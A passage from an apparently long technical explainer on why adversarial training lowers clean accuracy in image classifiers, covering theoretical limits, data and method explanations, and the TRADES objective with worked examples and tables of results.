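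The theorem holds for any data distribution, provided the two classes are equally common and the set of changes open to the attacker satisfies some mild technical conditions. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) used the same mathematics to derive further limits on the error of any classifier under attack, including some that depend on the geometry of data with many features.

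A problem can have a minimum robust error without a trade-off, as the wide strips do. Robustness reduces clean accuracy only if some other classifier has a lower robust error than the best clean classifier. If the minimum is near zero, overlap gives no reason to expect a loss, and Bhagoji and colleagues found that the pairs of image classes they tested were very well separated under the usual ℓ∞ limit.

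### Attacks that fit the data badly

Two bell-shaped classes show when overlap leads to a trade-off. Suppose the inputs of each class form a cloud of the same size and shape, one centred at μ and the other at −μ. The clouds overlap, so even the classifier most accurate on clean inputs makes some errors. Bhagoji and colleagues proved that the most robust classifier for such data is linear, meaning it separates the classes with a flat boundary.

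The shape of the perturbation set determines whether this boundary also gives the best clean accuracy. If the set has the same shape as the clouds, as when the clouds are round and the attacker is limited by total distance (ℓ2), one classifier is best at every attack strength. Attacks raise its error, but training for robustness would not change the classifier, so there is no trade-off.

The result changes if the clouds are round and the attacker can move every feature by up to ε (ℓ∞). The attacker can then completely cancel any feature whose mean is smaller than ε. The most robust classifier ignores those features and gives less weight to the others, while the classifier with the best clean accuracy uses every feature.

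Suppose that one feature has a mean of 2 for the positive class and −2 for the negative class, and that 100 others have means of 0.2 and −0.2, all with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier with the best clean accuracy reaches 99.8%, but its accuracy falls to 89.8% against an attacker who can shift each feature by up to ε = 0.2. The most robust classifier uses only the strong feature and has 97.7% clean and 96.4% robust accuracy. It gives up about two points of clean accuracy, and no amount of data would recover them. The loss is much smaller than in the example from Tsipras and colleagues, but both occur because many weak features are useful together and an attacker can move all of them at once.

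The same mismatch can arise with an ℓ2 attacker if the clouds are stretched because some features are noisier than others. Kumano (2026) proved in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* that this produces a lasting loss in a simplified transformer, the type of network behind language models. The model reads a list of labelled points instead of text, works out from them how two bell-shaped classes differ, and labels a new point that an attacker may have moved. It is trained on many tasks that are rotated copies of one another, and it uses the same weights for every task.

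Let μᵢ be the mean of a feature and λᵢ its variance, a measure of how noisy it is. For data whose features vary independently, the best clean classifier gives each feature the weight μᵢ/λᵢ. The most robust classifier gives it the weight

μᵢ / (λᵢ + τ)

where τ is zero without an attacker and grows with the attacker's reach. Take two features with the same mean and with variances of 1 and 0.01. The best clean classifier gives the quiet feature 100 times as much weight as the noisy one. At τ = 1, the most robust classifier gives it only about twice as much. A quiet feature is very informative in clean data, but a small push on it misleads a classifier that depends on it heavily.

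If all the useful features are equally noisy, adding τ multiplies every weight by the same factor, so the two classifiers give the same answers. If they aren't, Kumano proved that adversarial training raises the clean error above its minimum by a constant amount, even with infinitely many training tasks and infinitely many labelled points in each. The constant depends on the data and on the attacker's reach. The proof requires a network with enough layers and an attacker whose reach is greater than zero but less than half the distance between the class centres. With infinitely many tasks and points, the adversarially trained network also reaches the lowest robust error any classifier could have, so its loss of clean accuracy can't come from a poor training method.

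Kumano also trained transformers with ordinary attention (the step that weighs the parts of the input against each other) on pairs of image classes. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, clean accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6% and robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4%. Results varied by several points between runs, so the fall on Caltech-256 is within the noise. The theorem can't show how much of either loss is inherent, because images do not form bell-shaped clouds and the training data were limited.

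### Classes of unequal size

Even round clouds and an ℓ2 attacker produce a trade-off if one class is more common than the other. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, worked out the exact frontier for this case. Let π be the share of the positive class, and let q = ln((1 − π)/π), which is zero when the classes are equally common. The best clean classifier answers "positive" when

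x·μ > q/2

where x·μ is the sum of the products of matching features. The most robust classifier uses the same rule with a smaller signal:

x·μ · (1 − ε/‖μ‖) > q/2

Here ‖μ‖ is the distance from the midpoint to either centre, and ε must be smaller than that. The two rules are identical when q is zero. Otherwise, the most robust classifier relies more on how common each class is, because the attacker weakens the evidence in the input.

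Dobriban and colleagues illustrated this with ‖μ‖ = 1, a positive class that makes up 20% of the data, and ε = 0.5. Their formulas give these results:

| | Best clean classifier | Most robust classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 11.2% | 13.7% |
| Robust error | 20.8% | 18.6% |
| Clean error on the rare class | 37.9% | 65.0% |
| Clean error on the common class | 4.5% | 0.9% |

The overall clean loss is 2.5 points, all of it on the rare class. The attacker halves the signal, which has the same effect on the boundary as making the common class 16 times as frequent as the rare one instead of four times. As a result, the most robust classifier mislabels nearly two thirds of the rare class even without an attack. Its robust error is only slightly below the 20% of a classifier that always gives the common label.

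This holds for every classifier because of a geometric property of bell-shaped clouds. A classifier makes a robust error on any input within ε of a region where it gives the wrong answer, so its robust error is the share of the cloud in that region after the region is expanded by ε in every direction. Among all regions that contain a given share of a bell-shaped cloud, those bounded by a single flat surface gain the least additional share when expanded. Dobriban and colleagues used this to show that for any classifier, some linear one has clean and robust errors that are no higher. The best linear classifiers therefore achieve every optimal trade-off between the two errors, and a deep network could not improve on them.

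With three classes, the most robust classifier may never predict one of them. Dobriban and colleagues placed three bell-shaped classes side by side on a line, with 30% of the data in the middle class and 35% in each of the others. The best clean classifier assigns an interval around the middle to the middle class. Against a strong enough attacker, a classifier that never predicts that class has a lower robust error. A slight change in the attacker's reach or in the data can also make the best robust classifier change abruptly from one form to another.

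These results are for normally distributed data and depend on specific conditions. For example, class imbalance cannot explain the loss on CIFAR-10, because all ten classes have the same number of images.

### How far robust training moves the boundary

A proof that some loss is unavoidable doesn't say whether it is large. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, set an upper limit on one measure of it, the distance between the boundary of the most robust classifier and that of the best clean one. For two classes, and with no restriction on the type of classifier, they proved that

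distance ≤ C · √ε, if the best clean boundary may have corners

distance ≤ C · ε, if it is smooth

where C depends on the data but not on ε. Corners make a difference because an attacker can fool a classifier on points close to its boundary, so a shorter boundary leaves fewer points exposed. Robust training therefore tends to round corners off. Morris and colleagues also gave examples which suggest that neither rate can be improved.

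Clean error should grow more slowly than this distance. At the best clean boundary, both labels are equally likely, so mislabeling a point there barely lowers expected accuracy. If the boundary moves by a small distance t, changing the labels of the points in between lowers clean accuracy by an amount proportional to t². In the example with unequal classes, cutting the attacker's reach from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts the clean loss from 2.5 points to about 0.04. For a smooth boundary and a weak attacker, then, the inherent loss can be real but too small to matter.

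The theorem requires the likelihood of each label to change gradually near the boundary, and the more likely label's lead to grow at some minimum rate with distance from the boundary. The strips don't meet these conditions because their labels switch abruptly. Their width also shrinks with ε, whereas the theorem keeps the data fixed as ε gets smaller. The example from Tsipras and colleagues also fails the conditions, since its strong feature takes only two values. Their theorem covers every classifier, not just linear ones as Morris and colleagues describe it, so a more flexible model could not avoid the loss. The two results differ in the kind of data they assume.

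For pictures, the limit on the distance may be too loose to be useful. When the boundary is smooth, C is proportional to the number of input values, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 picture. Multiplying 3,072 by ε = 8/255 gives about 96, but colour values only range from 0 to 1, so the limit is informative only if the constant of proportionality is very small. Morris and colleagues also proved a version for finite datasets, but the number of examples it requires grows exponentially with the number of input values, and would have thousands of digits for CIFAR-10 pictures at the usual ε.

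## When the loss comes from data, method or definition

The proofs that a loss of accuracy is unavoidable apply only to data that meet their conditions. For real images, the easiest condition to check is whether images from different classes are within the attacker's reach of each other. If they aren't, the loss must have another source, such as too few examples, a poor training method or a definition of robustness that requires the wrong behavior.

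### Distances between classes

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far each picture is from the closest picture with a different label, using the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest difference in any single colour value. An attacker who can change each colour value by at most ε can turn two pictures into the same input only if they are at most 2ε apart. The datasets in the study included SVHN, which consists of photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of the ImageNet classes.

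| Dataset | ε | 2ε | Smallest distance between training pictures of different classes | Smallest distance from a test picture to a training picture of another class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Every distance is larger than 2ε. The SVHN figure leaves out three of 73,257 training examples, which were either duplicates with conflicting labels or very noisy. On MNIST, the classes stay apart even at the larger limit of 0.3 that other researchers use.

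Yang and colleagues proved that if all classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier labels every input correctly even after an attacker has moved it by up to r. With two classes, its score is

f(x) = [ distance from x to the negative class − distance from x to the positive class ] / 2r

and its answer is the sign of the score, so it simply picks the nearer class. Suppose an attacker moves a CIFAR-10 cat by 0.031. If the measured distances hold for all pictures, the altered cat is at most 0.031 from the nearest cat and at least 0.181 from everything else, so the classifier still answers "cat". Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off on images is not inherent. They pointed out that the classes in the theorem by Tsipras and colleagues are not separated in this way, because normally distributed noise has no upper limit.

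The distance test is easy to pass, however, because two unrelated pictures with 3,072 values each nearly always differ a lot in at least one value. If someone labelled a collection of such pictures by tossing a coin, the classes would still be far apart, but nobody could predict the label of a new picture. The measurements also show only that test pictures are far from other classes, not that they are close to their own. The classifier in the proof needs the distance to every possible cat picture, including those nobody has taken.

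The training runs by Yang and colleagues show how far existing methods are from producing such a classifier. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network correctly labelled 99.8% of clean training pictures and 93.5% of attacked ones, but only 83.5% of clean test pictures and 43.5% of attacked ones. An ordinary network correctly labelled 100% of clean training pictures and 93.8% of clean test pictures. Compared with the ordinary network, the robust one therefore lost about ten points of clean accuracy on test pictures and almost none on training pictures. It was large enough to be both accurate and robust on the 50,000 training pictures, but it generalised poorly.

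Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, is a standard remedy for poor generalisation. On SVHN, it raised one robust method's clean accuracy from 92.4% to 95.2% and its robust accuracy from 51.4% to 55.2%. The method's clean accuracy was then 1.5 points below that of an ordinary network with dropout. Dropout helped less on CIFAR-10, where the best robust network reached 86.4% clean accuracy, compared with 93.9% for the ordinary one. These robust accuracies were measured with a ten-step attack that is weaker than AutoAttack.

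### Too few examples

Robust classifiers may generalise poorly because robustness takes more data to learn. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that it does for data drawn from two spherical Gaussian classes.

In a two-class problem, each input has 10,000 features. Each feature has a mean of 1 for the positive class and −1 for the negative class, and noise with a standard deviation of 5. A classifier can use the values of a single labelled example as its weights, with their signs reversed if the example is negative. It labels about 99.99% of new inputs correctly, because slight agreements across 10,000 features add up.

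But most of each weight is noise, and the attacker gains from every weight whether or not it carries information. With ε = 0.5, the attacker can lower the score of a positive input by about 20,000, while the average score is only 10,000, so robust accuracy is almost zero. If the designer averages ten examples, much of the noise in the weights cancels out. The attacker can then lower the score by only about 7,500, and robust accuracy rises above 99%.

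In general, if one example is enough for ordinary accuracy, the number needed for robustness grows in proportion to ε²√d, where d is the number of features. No learning algorithm can do much better, because with fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, every algorithm has a robust error close to 50%, no better than always giving the same answer.

In this model, equal weights maximize both clean and robust accuracy, so there is no inherent trade-off. The shortage of data directly explains low robust accuracy, but explaining why adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy requires another mechanism.

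Schmidt and colleagues also studied data in which every feature is either −1 or +1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each feature to −1 or +1 undoes any small change, and it needs no more examples than ordinary learning does. The pixels in MNIST are nearly all black or white, which may be why robust classifiers lose so little accuracy there. Adding a rounding step to networks trained on MNIST greatly reduced the number of examples they needed to be robust.

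The extra examples don't need labels. A robust classifier has to give the same answer throughout the neighbourhood of each picture, and checking that doesn't require knowing the right answer. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) used robust self-training. They trained an ordinary classifier on the labelled pictures, used it to guess labels for unlabelled ones, and then trained a second classifier for robustness on both sets. They proved that in Schmidt's bell-shaped model this method needs only as many labels as ordinary learning. Some of the guesses are wrong, but as long as most are right, averaging cancels out the noise and preserves the signal.

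Carmon and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled pictures from the larger collection CIFAR-10 came from. Clean accuracy rose to 89.7%, from 84.9% for TRADES trained on the labelled pictures alone, and robust accuracy rose to 62.5% from 55.4%. On SVHN they removed the labels from 531,000 extra pictures and still gained four to ten points of robust accuracy. Restoring the true labels added at most one point.

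### Correct examples that make a classifier worse

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) showed how a shortage of data can also lower clean accuracy. Adversarial training adds altered pictures with correct labels, and a small regression problem shows why adding correct examples may lower accuracy.

Suppose the right answer is a weighted sum of three input values, with weights 1, 0 and 2. The learner sees one example, with input (0, 0, 1) and answer 2. Many sets of weights fit it, and the learner picks the one with the lowest sum of squares, which is (0, 0, 2). The learner then sees a second example, with input (1, 1, 0) and the correct answer, 1. The weights with the lowest sum of squares that fit both examples are (½, ½, 2). The first weight has moved towards its true value of 1, but the second has moved away from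 its true value of 0.

The effect on accuracy depends on how much each input value varies in ordinary data. If the variance is 1 for the first value and 10 for the second, an error in the second weight counts ten times as much as an equal error in the first, and the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. The task itself doesn't require this loss, because the true weights fit both examples perfectly. Adding a third example with input (1, 0, 0) would eliminate it.

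Robust self-training also repairs it, by using unlabelled inputs to learn which errors matter. Among the weights that fit both examples, the learner now picks those whose predictions on ordinary inputs are closest to the first learner's. This gives weights of about (0.91, 0.09, 2) and an error of 0.09. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that for problems of this kind, with unlimited unlabelled data, the method never has a higher clean error than ordinary training, and its robust error equals its clean error.

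Neural networks come with no such guarantee, but robust self-training helps them too. Raghunathan and colleagues compared the following classifiers on CIFAR-10, using the same 500,000 unlabelled pictures and a 20-step attack with ε = 8/255:

| Training | Unlabelled pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, with guessed labels | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
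| Mądry's adversarial training | None | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Robust self-training with Mądry's method | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |

Training against rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about a tenth of the picture's width raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%, and adding unlabelled pictures raised it to 95.8%. The loss therefore depends on which changes the attacker may make, and some kinds of robustness don't reduce clean accuracy.

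Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less as they added labelled pictures, and they took this as a sign that the loss would vanish with unlimited data. In experiments by Tsipras and colleagues, the loss appeared only as the datasets grew. Both patterns could be correct. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Min and colleagues in which, against a weak attacker, the loss first grows with the number of examples and then shrinks to nothing. Against a strong attacker, who can change the true answer, the loss remains even with unlimited data.

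### Classifiers that are too simple

More data can't help if no classifier of the kind in use is both accurate and robust. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes tasks where this happens. In one, each of n features equals the label, +1 or −1, with probability 0.51 and its opposite with probability 0.49. A classifier that adds up the features is almost always right when n is large. With 100,000 features, the sum averages 2,000 in the right direction, more than six standard deviations from zero. But an attacker who can change each feature by up to ε = ½ can shift the sum by 50,000, which is enough to reverse the prediction.

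In this setting, every linear classifier is vulnerable to attack. Linear classifiers trade accuracy against robustness because adding up more features improves accuracy but also gives the attacker more to exploit. A classifier that rounds each feature to −1 or +1 before adding is nearly perfect in both accuracy and robustness, so the trade-off exists only among classifiers too simple to do this rounding.

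Rounding is a small addition, but Nakkiran's other task has no such easy fix. Its input contains a string of bits and one extra number, which reveals the answer but is so small that an attacker can erase it. A classifier must then compute the answer from the bits, and Nakkiran chose a function that takes exponential time to compute. A perfectly robust classifier exists, but it would take too long to run.

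Complexity probably matters for real networks. Small networks failed completely under adversarial training in experiments by Mądry and colleagues, and larger ones have since done better. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) reported that three small networks, trained on an artificial two-class problem, learned much simpler boundaries than robustness required. A classifier that copied the label of the nearest training example was far more robust.

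Raghunathan and colleagues objected that a shortage of capacity doesn't fit the evidence well, because deep networks are flexible enough to memorise random labels. The near-perfect scores on training pictures in the runs by Yang and colleagues support this objection but don't settle the matter, because a network can memorise 50,000 answers without being able to compute the rule that would classify new pictures correctly. Morris and colleagues present their limit on how far robust training moves the boundary as the counterpart of Nakkiran's result, since it applies when a classifier may take any shape.

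### Margins wider than necessary

A classifier's margin at an image is how far the image can move in a given direction before the classifier's answer changes. To resist an attacker who can move the image by at most ε, the classifier needs a margin of more than ε in every direction. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-off*, found that adversarial training widens the margin in some directions by much more than robustness requires, and that this reduces accuracy. Pushing the boundary too far from one class puts some images of another class on the wrong side of it.

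Their remedy was to add "helper" examples with deliberately wrong labels, which discourage the network from extending a class too far. This raised clean accuracy without lowering robustness. Hameed and Buesser (2022), in *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, used helper examples to address a related problem, the fall in robust accuracy when adversarial training goes on too long. The usual ways to prevent this fall reduce clean accuracy further. Helper examples recovered some clean accuracy without lowering robustness.

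Liang, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training*, traced the excess to using one ε for every picture. A picture close to the boundary can land among pictures of another class after a change of 8/255, and the network then has to bend its boundary around it. When Liang and colleagues raised ε in training, robust accuracy rose by less and less while clean accuracy kept falling. Their method gives each picture its own limit. Pictures that the network mislabels get no change, and the others get a limit based on their current margins. A second network, trained with the weaker limit of 6/255, guides training to keep the boundary from moving too far. On CIFAR-10, the method had higher clean accuracy than other forms of adversarial training, with similar robustness.

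*Robust Alignment*, the 2026 method that improved both accuracies, began with an experiment on boundary pictures, which the network labels correctly but mislabels under an attack with a tenth of the usual limit. Shrinking or removing the adversarial changes to these pictures during training made almost no difference to the final robust accuracy, and small changes gave better clean accuracy than full ones. Doing the same to the other pictures destroyed much of the robustness. Some of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training therefore brings no gain in robustness.

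The method therefore uses small, fixed changes for boundary pictures. It also adds a consistency rule. For each picture, the method makes two edited versions, attacks both and blends the results. The network's answer for this blend has to match the same blend of its answers for the two unattacked versions. The aim is for the network's internal response to shift gradually as a picture changes, even while the label stays the same.

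Researchers still disagree about how to treat pictures near the boundary. *Improving Adversarial Robustness* put a stronger penalty on the pictures most vulnerable to attack, which is roughly the opposite approach, and it also improved both standard and robust accuracy. If opposite treatments both help, neither improvement is good evidence for the explanation behind it. But all of these methods get better results from the same data, so part of the loss from standard adversarial training must come from the method.

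### Labels that change within the perturbation set

The usual definition of robust accuracy requires the classifier to give the original label to every input within ε of the original. This requirement is wrong if the true label changes inside that region, as in the example with narrow strips.

In 2022, Pang and colleagues proposed comparing the classifier's answer at each altered input with the true label probabilities at that input, instead of with the original input's label. Under this definition, the classifier that follows the strips exactly has a robust error of 0 instead of 100%. More generally, a classifier that gives the true probabilities everywhere is optimal on both clean and altered inputs, so the inherent trade-off disappears.

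The revised definition can hide the danger to a system that faces real attackers. In the example with one strong feature and many weak ones, the best clean classifier gives attacked inputs the more likely label too, so its answers count as correct under the revised definition. Yet an attacker who starts from a genuine positive input and wants it classified as "negative" still succeeds 99.87% of the time. The revised definition is right when the change really turns the input into something else, as in the strips, but misleading when the input keeps its true label and only resembles the other class.

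A classifier can also be too stable. In 2020, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues made small changes to handwritten digits so that people saw a different digit, but classifiers trained or proven to be robust kept their original answer. Those answers were correct under the usual definition of robustness, and training the classifiers to be more robust made them more prone to this mistake.

The human study in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* estimated that human robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90% at ε = 8/255, because some attacks leave the picture ambiguous. This is consistent with the large distances that Yang and colleagues measured, because they compared pictures within the dataset, which doesn't include the altered, ambiguous ones. But this estimate weakens the argument from human vision that the loss is contingent, which Raghunathan and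 colleagues also make, because people are not perfectly robust at this limit, though they are much more robust than networks.

### Almost every change instead of every change

Probabilistic robustness measures the chance that the classifier is right after a random change drawn from a chosen distribution around the input, instead of requiring it to resist every allowed change.

The trade-off can disappear if robustness is defined as withstanding random changes rather than changes chosen to cause errors. If each of the 10,000 weak features in the earlier example moves by a random amount of up to 0.06 in either direction, the changes cancel out, and the classifier that is most accurate on unchanged inputs loses almost no accuracy. Nakkiran's simple classifiers also withstand random changes but fail against chosen ones.

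Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, turned this goal into a training method. It generates several altered versions of each picture and weights each in proportion to exp(−c · loss), where c is a constant, so versions with higher loss get less weight. With c = 1, two versions with losses of 1 and 3 get weights of 88% and 12%, whereas Mądry's adversarial training would use only the version with a loss of 3. The method consistently improved probabilistic robustness, and adding the same weighting to standard adversarial training could also improve probabilistic robustness.

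Probabilistic robustness is a sensible goal for a camera that has to cope with random noise. It protects much less against an attacker who searches for the rare changes that work, because the attacker can use those changes every time. A smaller loss of accuracy under this definition is therefore weak evidence of how much accuracy a classifier would lose by resisting adaptive attacks.

### How much of the gap these causes explain

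Data has the clearest measured effect. Without extra images, Mądry's adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points. When both the ordinary and the robust classifier had 500,000 extra unlabelled images, the difference was 4.6 points. Both need the extra data for a fair comparison, because the ordinary classifier also improved with it. The extra images thus removed about two fifths of the loss, and robust accuracy rose by almost 13 points.

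The most robust CIFAR-10 model, trained with 300 million generated images, is only 2.3 points less accurate on clean images than an ordinary WRN-28-10. By that comparison, data and scale have removed about 70% of the original accuracy loss. This probably overstates the reduction, because an ordinary network of the same size, trained with the same images, would likely score above 96%.

The effects of better training methods are smaller and harder to add up. Dropout raised clean accuracy by less than two points on CIFAR-10, and a wide margin may be a symptom of too little data, in which case the data and method explanations partly cover the same loss. The definition of robustness accounts for little of the clean-accuracy gap on CIFAR-10, since most altered images still show the same thing, but it matters more for the ceiling on robust accuracy.

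The main gap in the case that the accuracy loss is avoidable is harder datasets. Robust models lose the most accuracy on CIFAR-100, and Yang and colleagues did not measure the distances between classes in CIFAR-100 or the full ImageNet. Even if those distances are large, the loss might be unavoidable. Images of two dog breeds can be far apart in pixel values while the details that distinguish the breeds are faint enough for an attacker to erase. A network would then need a sturdier way to tell the breeds apart, and it is unknown whether an equally accurate one exists.

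The strongest evidence that the whole loss comes from data, method or definition would be a robust classifier that is as accurate as an ordinary one of the same size trained on the same pictures. In Bunzel's comparison, no CIFAR-10 model with the ℓ∞ limit reached even the approximate baseline for ordinary classifiers.

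## TRADES: setting the balance with one number

When robust training lowers clean accuracy, a designer has to decide how much accuracy to give up. Mądry's adversarial training has no direct control for this. It trains only on altered pictures, and the obvious way to soften it, reducing ε, also weakens the attacks it trains the network to resist. TRADES, the 2019 method from Zhang and colleagues, keeps ε fixed and adds a trade-off weight, a number that sets how much robustness counts relative to clean accuracy.

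### Clean error plus boundary error

A robust error can arise in two ways. Either the classifier already mislabels the input, so the attacker has nothing to do, or it labels the input correctly but the attacker can push the input across the decision boundary, the surface where the score f is zero and the answer changes. No input belongs to both groups, so

R_rob(f) = R_nat(f) + R_bdy(f)

where R_bdy is the boundary error:

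R_bdy(f) = Pr[ X is within ε of the decision boundary and f(X)·Y > 0 ]

Boundary error is the share of answers that are correct but that an attacker can overturn, so it equals clean accuracy minus robust accuracy. The ordinary WRN-28-10 on RobustBench has a clean error of 5.22% and a boundary error of 94.78%. The TRADES network listed there has a clean error of 15.08% and a boundary error of 31.84%, which is about 10 points more clean error and 63 points less boundary error.

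The equation holds for every classifier and does not imply a trade-off. A method that lowered clean error and left boundary error unchanged would raise robust accuracy by the same amount. A trade-off arises only if moving the boundary away from some inputs means mislabelling others, as in the narrow-strips example.

### A substitute for counting errors

Training lowers a loss through many small adjustments to the network's weights. The number of errors is a poor loss for this purpose, because a small adjustment usually changes no answers and so gives no sign of which way to go. A surrogate loss is a substitute that changes gradually with the score. One example is the logistic loss:

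φ(f(x)·y) = log₂(1 + e^(−f(x)·y))

For an input with label +1, a score of 2 gives this loss a value of 0.18, a score of 0 gives 1, and a score of −2 gives 3.07. The loss is at least 1 for every wrong answer, so its average is never below the error rate.

A surrogate also has to favour the right classifier, so Zhang and colleagues require it to be classification-calibrated. This means that wherever one label is more likely, a score with the wrong sign has a higher expected loss than the best possible score. For each such surrogate, a function ψ limits how far the clean error can be from its minimum, based on how far the average surrogate loss is from its own minimum.

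Their Theorem 3.1 combines this with the split into clean and boundary error. Let R\*_nat be the lowest clean error any classifier can have, R_φ(f) the average surrogate loss, and R\*_φ the lowest value that loss can take. Then for every classifier, every data distribution and every λ > 0,

R_rob(f) − R\*_nat ≤ ψ⁻¹( R_φ(f) − R\*_φ ) + E[ max over X′ within ε of X of φ( f(X)·f(X′)/λ ) ]

The ψ⁻¹ term limits the excess clean error, and the expectation limits the boundary error. If an input is within ε of the boundary, some allowed change makes its score zero or flips its sign. The product f(X)·f(X′) is then zero or negative, and the surrogate loss is at least 1. The average worst-case loss is therefore at least the share of inputs near the boundary, which is at least the boundary error. Dividing the product by a positive λ doesn't change its sign, so the bound holds for every positive λ and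 doesn't determine which value to choose.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that no bound of this form can be tighter for all data distributions. To see how tight it is in practice, they trained networks to tell handwritten 1s from 3s. The left side of the inequality was about 0.6 percentage points and the right side about 1.2. The gap is small, but the bound was about twice the quantity it limits, and the task was very easy.

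### The training objective

TRADES trains a network to minimise a simplified version of the right side. It drops ψ⁻¹ and relies on λ to make up for the omission, so the theorem motivates the method but doesn't guarantee its results. With more than two classes, the objective is

min over θ of E[ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ within ε of x of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

Here f(x) is the network's list of probabilities, one for each class. The first term, the clean term, compares the network's output on the original picture with the label. The second, the consistency term, compares its outputs on the original and altered pictures. The trade-off weight is 1/λ, so a larger weight puts more emphasis on robustness. In the usual implementation, the consistency term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different.

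Suppose the network assigns a picture of a cat a 90% probability of "cat" and 10% of "dog", and assigns the worst altered version 50% for each. The clean term is −ln 0.9 = 0.11. The consistency term is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37. With a weight of 1 on the consistency term, the total loss is 0.47. With a weight of 6, it is 2.31, nearly all of it from the consistency term.

Mądry's adversarial training would use only the altered picture, comparing the network's answer with the label for a loss of −ln 0.5 = 0.69. The two methods differ most when the network is wrong from the start. Suppose it gives "dog" 80% for both the original cat picture and every altered version. The loss in adversarial training is −ln 0.2 = 1.61. TRADES has the same total loss, but all of it comes from the clean term, because the consistency term is zero when the answer never changes.

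This separation lets a single weight set the balance. At a weight of zero, TRADES is ordinary training. At a very large weight, the consistency term dominates, and a network can reduce it to zero by giving every picture the same answer, which is right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. Raising the weight therefore can't improve robust accuracy indefinitely.

### The training loop

On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues repeated these steps for each batch of 128 pictures:

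1. Copy each picture and add a tiny amount of random noise to the copy (a standard deviation of 0.001, with colour values from 0 to 1).
2. Work out, for each colour value in the copy, which direction increases the difference between the network's answers on the copy and the original. Move the value by 0.007 in that direction, and bring back any value that is now more than ε = 0.031 from the original. Do this ten times.
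3. Add up the clean term and the weighted consistency term for the batch, and adjust the network's weights to lower the total.

The noise in step 1 is necessary because the search follows the slope of the consistency term. If the copy were identical to the original, the term would be at its minimum of zero, where the slope is also zero, and the search would never leave the original picture. Adversarial training avoids this problem because its loss compares the answer with the label and normally has a nonzero slope at the original picture.

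The ten search steps make training more than ten times slower than usual. Each new trade-off weight also requires a new training run.

### The exchange rate between clean and robust accuracy

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of the weight by training a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, on CIFAR-10 and a small network on MNIST, using the same ten values of the weight for both. The limit was ε = 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on MNIST. The table shows eight of the ten values.

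| Trade-off weight (1/λ) | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | MNIST clean | MNIST robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 99.41% | 91.09% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% | 99.38% | 92.18% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 99.35% | 93.21% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 99.28% | 94.75% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 99.29% | 95.45% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 99.24% | 95.57% |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% | 99.16% | 95.65% |
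| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 99.16% | 95.65% |

On CIFAR-10, raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.30 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.15, a loss of about 0.24 clean points for each robust point gained. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 5.29 points and raises robust accuracy by only 5.96, a loss of 0.89 clean points per robust point. This ratio also rises within these ranges, from 0.16 between weights of 0.1 and 0.2 to about 2.2 between 3 and 5. The last figure is rough, because the gain of 0.97 robust points is only about three times the variation that Zhang and colleagues reported at those settings.

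On MNIST, the whole range costs only about 0.05 clean points per robust point.

Varying the weight can't show that this loss of clean accuracy is inherent, because the trade-off also depends on the network and the training method. With the larger WRN-34-10, raising the weight from 1 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 88.64% to 84.92% and raised robust accuracy from 49.14% to 56.61%, a loss of 0.50 clean points per robust point gained. Mądry's adversarial training had 87.30% clean and 47.04% robust accuracy under the same attack, so TRADES with a weight of 1 was better on both. The top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench is better on both than every setting in the table, even though its robust accuracy was measured under a stronger attack.

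### Overestimated robustness at low weights

The CIFAR-10 robust accuracies in the table come from a 20-step search that follows the slope of the loss, a standard attack in 2019. AutoAttack, published in 2020, lowers the robust accuracy of the WRN-34-10 trained with a weight of 6 from 56.61% to about 53%.

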